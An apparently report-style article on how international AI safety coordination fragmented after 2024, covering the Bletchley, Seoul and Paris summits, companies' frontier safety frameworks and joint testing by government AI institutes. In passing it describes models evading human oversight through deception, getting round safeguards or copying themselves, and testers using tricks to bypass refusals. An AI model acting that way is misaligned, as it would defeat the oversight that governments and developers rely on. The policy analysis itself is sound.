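# The fragmentation of international AI safety coordination since 2024

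## What states agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by governments to agree on the dangers posed by the most capable AI systems, test those systems, and decide what developers should do before releasing them. It took shape on 1 November 2023, when 28 states, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a common text at Bletchley Park in England. From 2024 on, the effort spread across a series of summits, several United Nations bodies, a network of government testing bodies, groups of partner states, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. These forums have different members and priorities.

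Fragmentation is the spread of one problem over several forums with different members, aims and texts. It is not necessarily harmful. Ten governments that trust one another can share test results that none of them would give to 190, and states planned from the beginning to use several forums. The Bletchley text refers four times to "existing international fora". Fragmentation becomes a problem when a state whose companies build some of the most capable models is absent from the forum where the others write the rules. Judging how far governments have diverged since 2024 requires knowing what they had agreed at Bletchley and at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

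### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At Bletchley the governments described these as models that could do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and they added certain narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The definition sets no threshold for model size, computing power or test scores, so it keeps up with the technology without redrafting. But nobody can look up whether a particular model qualifies, and one that qualified in 2023 may have stopped qualifying long ago.

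An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model for help with a cyberattack, first in plain words and then with tricks to get around its refusals. An AI institute is a government body that runs such tests on advanced models, whether its name refers to safety, security or standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and a minister told the UK Parliament it was the world's first.

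A declaration is a political text that states can sign or endorse without taking on obligations under international law. It can still set an agenda. Once 28 governments have written that AI systems may escape human control, officials in each of them have grounds to ask for staff and money to study the problem. States can also use a declaration to start a process, by setting a next meeting or commissioning a report. And a declaration makes backsliding more embarrassing, because journalists, watchdogs and other governments can compare a state's conduct with the text.

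A declaration is not legally binding. No court will hear a complaint that a state ignored it, it gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre, and a new government can drop it without breaking any law.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The United Kingdom convened the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the countries agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.

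The Bletchley Declaration traces the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning that a system does not do what people intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The states were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they noted that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. Their gravest warning was of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. Earlier in the text, they made a general call to address the more familiar problems of bias, privacy, fairness and manipulated content.

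The Declaration's main achievement is that two rival powers signed this diagnosis. The signatories agreed on much less about remedies. They committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies". Each state would write its own rules, and all accepted that these would differ with national circumstances and law. The states assigned developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The text sets no level of risk that a model must stay below and no test that it must pass. The only date in it is 2024, when the states promised to meet again.

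The summit did start several processes. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that hosts had been chosen for the next summits, and the participants started work on a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and another is planned for Geneva in 2027.

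*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early results to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and ability to win concrete commitments from governments and industry. It also describes the series as an "improvised sequence" and makes recommendations on who hosts, what kind of secretariat to have, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often to meet. Because so much of this is still open, the guest list and theme could change a good deal from one host to the next.

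A broad group of states signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the G7 countries (seven large advanced economies), Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the number of states to 29.

On 2 November, a smaller group of leaders met to discuss the testing of AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, together with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. Fewer than half of the states that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before took part. China did not, although the summit is remembered for including it.

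### The three government texts of Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments adopted three texts there, which the Australian government later collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A group of companies also made separate promises.

| Text | Date | Names under it | China's government |
|---|---|---|---|
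| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 states and the EU, with AI developers | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science | 21 May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | No |
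| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; 20 from February 2025 | Companies only; one Chinese firm at first, then three |

At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Its key promise is to support efforts to create or expand AI institutes and to promote cooperation on safety research among them. According to the Asia Business Daily, Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, presented it as raising the Bletchley agreement from the level of ministers to that of heads of state and government.

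At Seoul, higher-ranking representatives agreed to a broader agenda. The leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as three "inter-related goals" and added passages on cultural diversity, environmental sustainability and the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not.

The leaders also wrote that they wished to protect and promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", and they endorsed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the G7's guidelines for AI developers. The Bletchley text mentions neither democratic values nor the rule of law. China seems very unlikely to have signed a text with those passages. But the leaders' group consisted of the same ten states and the EU that had met without China on the second day at Bletchley, so China did not leave it in Seoul.

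The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the same leaders attached as an annex, is the most practical of their documents. Its proposed steps include sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets. Many of these steps are qualified by "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", and the list opens with "may include", so no government made even a political commitment to share a particular result.

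The key promise is the last one, a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government noted at the time that the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes as well as Britain, and the network began in November 2024. The phrase "key partners" suggests a smaller group than the "internationally inclusive" research network of Bletchley. Governments share sensitive findings about a model's weaknesses more readily with allies than with rivals, so a testing network meant for sharing them was always likely to have fewer members than a declaration has signatories.

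On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers adopted a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which begins with the names of 27 states and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the original Bletchley list but not on this one, which adds Mexico and New Zealand.

The Seoul ministers described the dangers much more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions biotechnology and issues of control in general terms. They described a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also described a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers recognised their "increasing role" in promoting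 credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries.

The ministers' key promise was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the threshold at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents this as a first step towards global standards, with proposals due for discussion before the next summit in France. The ministers called it an "ambition", but it was the first time that this many governments had set out to define an unacceptable level of AI risk together.

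As the promises became more specific, the list of states narrowed. The main change was China's absence from the text in which governments took up thresholds. The number of states fell only from 28 to 27, and the leaders' smaller group was not new. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, regularly grades companies' safety practices, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading AI developers. Three of them, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese. A threshold agreed without China's government would leave that third of the list to other rules.

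The official texts list names without reasons, so they don't show whether the sharper wording kept China away. The ministerial statement contains no mention of democratic values that would explain China's absence, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both endorsed it. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, which is unlikely to reflect rivalry with Washington. The pattern suggests that more states will sign a broad diagnosis than shared measures, but two summits are too few to establish this.

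### The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The most demanding text agreed at Seoul came from companies. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and Mistral is French. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai, is Chinese, although the Chinese government endorsed none of the summit's texts.

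The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it deals with severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The core of the framework is a threshold of intolerable risk. A developer might, for example, set the threshold at a model being able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer then tests its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close they come to the threshold.

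If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies measures that it has described in advance. It may change the model's behaviour or tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. It then assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, work continues. If no measure can bring it below, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

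This is strong for a voluntary text, which also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The text is weak because it lets the companies judge themselves. Each company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides what the results mean. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, if they explain the changes publicly. The text contains no exception for when a competitor carries on, which became important later.

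### How the companies kept their promises

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first compared such policies after the Seoul summit and found three detailed examples, according to an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By about the time of the Paris deadline, there were eleven. An early 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI.

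Seven of the 20 signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Of the original 16 signatories, ten had published a framework, two (IBM and Samsung) had published something partial and four had published nothing. Nvidia published a framework soon afterwards, and METR (2025) counted twelve policies in March.

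Fewer companies met the stricter standard used by The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline of 10 February. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Meta and xAI are among the ten despite appearing on METR's list, because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project compared its contents with the commitment. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the results from The Midas Project's tracker as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

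Reviewers have repeatedly criticized the companies' safety frameworks as vague. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve published frameworks, similarly finds the commitments so loosely worded that it is hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. By adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers, a company could score 54% in that assessment, three times the median of about 18%.

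By mid-2026 the companies' frameworks were longer, but the central promise had weakened. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul, still had no framework about sixteen months after the Seoul deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed.

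The same index describes a retreat from the pledge to hold models back. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if rivals release risky systems without similar safeguards. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backed away from its own. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The institute campaigns on these risks and its grades are the opinions of seven reviewers, but anyone can check the changes in published frameworks.

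The Midas Project saw a similar pattern in day-to-day conduct. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in Model Republic, says that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with a model release.

Mistral and Z.ai broke their Seoul commitment to publish a framework. Whether the other companies broke their commitments depends on how one reads the clause that allows approaches to evolve. A company can argue that it changed its approach and explained why, as the text permits. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model applies whenever mitigations cannot keep its risk below the threshold, and a rival's behaviour does not lower that risk.

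The companies' argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops while others continue, a less careful one may produce the same dangerous capability a few months later. The reviewers reply that every developer can reason this way, so nobody stops and all of them have an incentive to race. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. Companies cannot arrange that among themselves, so it would require an agreement between governments. The only text from the two summits that both the United States and China endorsed contains neither a threshold nor a means of verification.

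## Paris, February 2025: the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign

The Seoul summit left the companies' safety frameworks and the governments' risk thresholds for the next summit to finish. France and India co-chaired that summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but France gave it a different subject.

### From safety to "action"

France called the meeting the AI Action Summit. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *France's AI Action Summit* that "action" meant adopting AI, and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than caution. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI for the public good, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and global AI governance. Severe risks had no theme of their own, though they could come up under trust or governance.

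The Paris summit was also much larger. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, came to Paris. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, compares the format to the Conference of the Parties, the UN's large climate meetings. Caroli thinks the size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI.

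Participants in Paris discussed severe risks mostly away from the main hall. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific study begun at Bletchley, in a back room. According to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

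### What the signatories agreed

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris Statement. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of signatories. It has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
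- innovation without concentrated markets
- good effects on work and growth
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- coordination of international governance

Three actions accompany these priorities. The most substantial is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, intended to support shared data, computing power, audits, funding and technical help. A footnote in the French presidency's version of the text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on jobs. According to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, the agency set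 10 April as the launch date for its observatory.

The Paris Statement differs most from the Bletchley Declaration in its treatment of risk. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the UK government's 2023 text of the declaration, counting compounds such as "risk-based", and once in the Paris Statement.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | A definition of frontier AI and its "particular safety risks" | Nothing |
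| Severity of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Misuse and loss of control | Both, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Nothing |
| False or manipulated content | Deceptive content and disinformation | "Risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | A note of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
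| Scientific work | Shared evidence on risks and a research network on frontier AI safety | A planned UN scientific panel; observatories on energy and jobs |
| Next meeting | Another summit in 2024 | Four other AI events, none of them in the summit series |

Outside the statement's list of adjectives, the Paris signatories included safety among the questions for a "global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on it. But they didn't take up the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on, and they set no new date for proposals. The statement also doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, published about a week earlier.

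On other matters, the Paris statement goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions clean energy and employment only as areas where AI was useful or already in use. The Paris statement addresses AI's own energy consumption, its effects on working conditions and the danger that a few companies dominate the market.

### Who signed

The Canadian list contains 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The states include China, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and all 27 EU members. The Élysée's press release of 11 February lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes several UN bodies, campaign groups and one company, Hugging Face, among the signatories.

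The list of signatories stayed open, and Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said more countries might join. Later counts differ slightly, with CSIS giving 61 countries and regional blocs and Climate Action giving 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also signed at Bletchley and, like Britain and the United States, are missing from the Canadian list, but only the British and American absences became an international dispute. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that multiple other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but he doesn't name them. The list was still open, so a country's absence from it is weaker evidence of refusal than an announcement would be.

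### The British objections

Britain said it agreed with much of the text. Its spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

Both complaints fit the text. On governance, the signatories called for dialogue, took note of work in other forums and reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel. They asked these bodies to complement one another and avoid duplication, but did not say which should do what. On security, the text contains nothing about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the Statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That limit explains why the Statement omits military AI, but not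 why it omits the risk of a commercial model helping a criminal or terrorist.

The complaints are less convincing as a full explanation of the refusal. A government can sign a text that leaves something out, as Britain did with the Bletchley Declaration, which contained no thresholds. Officials also described the problem in different ways. On the day, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, told MLex that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", which sounds like an objection to what the text contained. Downing Street said that the text did not reflect British positions "on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

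Clark (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of 7 March, that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" but could not reach agreement on every part. She added that it had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. Concern for the environment or for workers therefore seems unlikely to have been the obstacle in itself.

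On 29 April, in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI*, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed. Lord Vallance, a minister, offered to write to her with the details. He had already given the governance and security objections in a written answer in February (Vallance, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham with almost the same sentence and again identified no passage.

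Many observers suspected that Britain had refused to sign to stay close to Washington. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI institute, had told Transformer that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

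Britain's security concern was probably real. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who represented Britain in Paris, has said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. But that concern doesn't fully explain why Britain refused to sign a text it mostly agreed with. Britain may also have wanted to avoid siding with Europe against the new American administration, though no minister has confirmed this.

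### The American case

The US government gave no comparable list of objections. The law firm Pinsent Masons called the government's precise reasons "unclear". The closest thing to an official explanation is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February.

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Finally, he said that the administration would pursue a "pro-worker" path, because AI would make people more productive and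 never replace them.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, whereas an open environment had drawn research money to the United States. He cited two EU laws as warnings, saying that the GDPR, which covers data protection, imposed endless compliance costs on small firms and that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

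Vance asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model. But he gave little weight to safety as a reason for rules. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Little of this applies directly to the Paris Statement, which imposes no regulations. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. They probably also disliked the promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". This is the only risk the signatories named, and it concerns the kind of content that Vance accused European governments of policing.

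The US government had changed since the country endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under President Joe Biden. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The word "inclusive" alone cannot explain the US refusal to sign, since it occurs six times in the Bletchley Declaration and only four times in the body of the Paris Statement.

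### Critics who wanted a stronger text

Researchers and developers made the opposite criticism, that the Statement did too little about safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) also quotes him calling the Statement's only route to safety, an open and inclusive process, "completely meaningless". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency given the pace of the technology. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign.

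Bradley made the most practical criticism, that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems, two areas where work had started at Bletchley and Seoul. Another expert, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within a few years. It would have been hard to get more than 100 delegations to agree to that. Repeating the Seoul promise on thresholds would have been easier, since many signatories had already made it.

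Some critics still saw value in the text. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", but asked for stronger efforts against systemic risks.

### The case for a wider agenda

France and India could answer that most countries do not build frontier models and have more immediate concerns. A government without data centres or AI companies has more to gain from cheaper access, training and a share of the computing power than from a promise to test the most advanced systems. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke of the challenge of not leaving out the global South. The United Nations Secretary-General has similarly warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

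The co-chairs also prepared for a broad agenda. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. The group looked for points of consensus on AI governance, covering technical standards, ethics guidelines, safety frameworks and public policy.

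Unlike Vance, France supported rules for AI. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said at the summit. The French Foreign Ministry says France wants AI to be inclusive, sustainable and trusted, and governed through existing forums such as the UN. A defence of the summit published by eTrade for all argues that the meeting usefully moved the debate from Bletchley's focus on risk towards innovation and the public good.

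The needs of poorer countries are a good reason to put development, energy and work on the agenda, but a weak reason to take severe risks off it. The Bletchley Declaration had addressed the digital divide and the UN's development goals while also warning of catastrophe, and the Seoul leaders had named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France's wish to present itself as an AI power, with investors attending, explains the omission better than the needs of poorer countries do.

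### Did safety lose in Paris?

Many people saw the two refusals as a defeat for AI safety, but the Future of Life Institute had opposed signing the Paris Statement because it thought the text did too little about safety. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, told the BBC that by not signing, Britain risked its credibility as a leader on "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI. His criticism depends on the Statement being a safety text.

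The institute's description is closer to the wording of the Paris statement, which set signatories no new tasks on frontier AI. China's signature is therefore not evidence that it had accepted stricter safety measures since Seoul, where it did not join the ministers' statement on thresholds. Britain's refusal to sign likewise does not show that it had given up on frontier AI safety.

The declaration no longer mentioned severe risks by the time the leaders arrived. Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January, and the final version differs only in small edits, such as the number of participating countries. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member state delegations had voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February. Vance spoke five days later, so his speech cannot have caused the omission.

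American officials may have influenced the Statement's text before declining to sign it. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, also claims that the American delegation demanded weaker safety wording and then refused to sign because of the language on diversity. If The Times was right, the United States got only the omission of existential risk, since the Statement covers both energy and the UN. But Bouverot's remarks suggest that the French organisers needed little persuading to leave it out. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell how far each side was responsible for the omission.

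Safety lost ground in Paris, mainly through the choice of themes and the drafting. The refusals to sign did a different kind of damage, because they meant that the governments hosting most of the leading frontier developers did not endorse the summit's main text, even though it would have required almost nothing of them.

### What followed in 2025

In March, Clark promised that Britain would take an active part in all future summits. Clark also listed bilateral work, the G7, the G20, the OECD's partnership on AI, the UN and the Council of Europe as places where Britain would discuss AI. None of these brings together the Bletchley signatories with the same focus on frontier risks, so the list shows how quickly one disagreement can divide discussion of a subject among many forums.

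At home, the British government planned AI legislation. It told the Lords in April that it planned to look at AGI and new, cutting-edge systems and leave existing uses of AI to the specialist regulators. In July Twycross repeated the "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would have to fit a "broader global approach to AI security" and keep the burden on businesses low, but she gave no date for a bill. The British AI institute had by then changed "safety" to "security" in its name, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name later in the year.

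The United States turned to a national programme. Vance told the summit that the administration was preparing an AI action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". American agencies asked the public for proposals. Vance also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Other countries could take part as partners and customers without a common declaration.

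European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and working through existing bodies instead, given the lack of tangible results. India nevertheless prepared to host the next summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to revive Bletchley's goals at that meeting. He argued that a single text on innovation, inclusion and extreme risk would be weak on all three, and that Washington would more readily accept a separate process for the most advanced models because it required no broad regulation. He suggested building on the testing work that Britain and the United States already did jointly, and opening it later to allied countries.

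## Joint model testing by government AI institutes

Government testing was one part of the Bletchley and Seoul programme that did not depend on the Paris Statement. Ten AI institutes and government offices had formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024, and they kept working together after the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. They have since met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul and published several joint tests. The tests show in unusual detail why competent teams can get different scores from the same model. They show much less about dangerous capabilities, because the institutes were mainly practising how to test together.

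### The ten members

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 20 and 21 November 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had announced the network at the Seoul summit in May, according to TIME. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

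Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent, on which the network is based, and were potential members. But in September 2024, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would take the last spot, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya is the only African member.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves in their mission statement as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". The United States became chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), an article by ANSI, the American body that coordinates industry standards. The members chose to work on synthetic content (text, images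 and sound made by AI), testing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment.

They also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, not for testing models. The figure comes from NIST's fact sheet on the launch. NIST is the US standards agency that housed the American institute.

The members had very unequal resources. Britain had put £100 million into its institute and the taskforce it grew out of, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Japan set up its institute inside a government information technology agency, and Singapore set up its own at Nanyang Technological University. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces EU rules for general-purpose models.

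### How "safety" left the names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It would focus on the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

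The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence, and to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. That last task is in tension with membership of an international network, because foreign regulators might later write a shared way of measuring risk into law.

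The network itself changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change for MLex on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The British government confirmed it a day later in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became the network's coordinator, and all ten members stayed.

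The new name omits the word "safety" and no longer indicates the purpose of the measurements. An institute can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack without saying what rate is too high. In the press release, the members wrote about measuring the capabilities of advanced AI and no longer mentioned minimising harm. The government presented public trust as a condition for adopting the technology.

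The network did less than its old name implied. Its first joint test was not meant to produce findings about safety. "Measurement" fairly describes what the institutes had been doing together all along, and the word probably also made it easier for CAISI to stay in the network.

### The joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. Two of its members, Singapore and South Korea, published a fourth on their own.

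| Exercise | Published | Institutes that ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 prompts, in full or in part, in ten languages |
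| Agents: fraud and leaks | July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models, with two more as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles |
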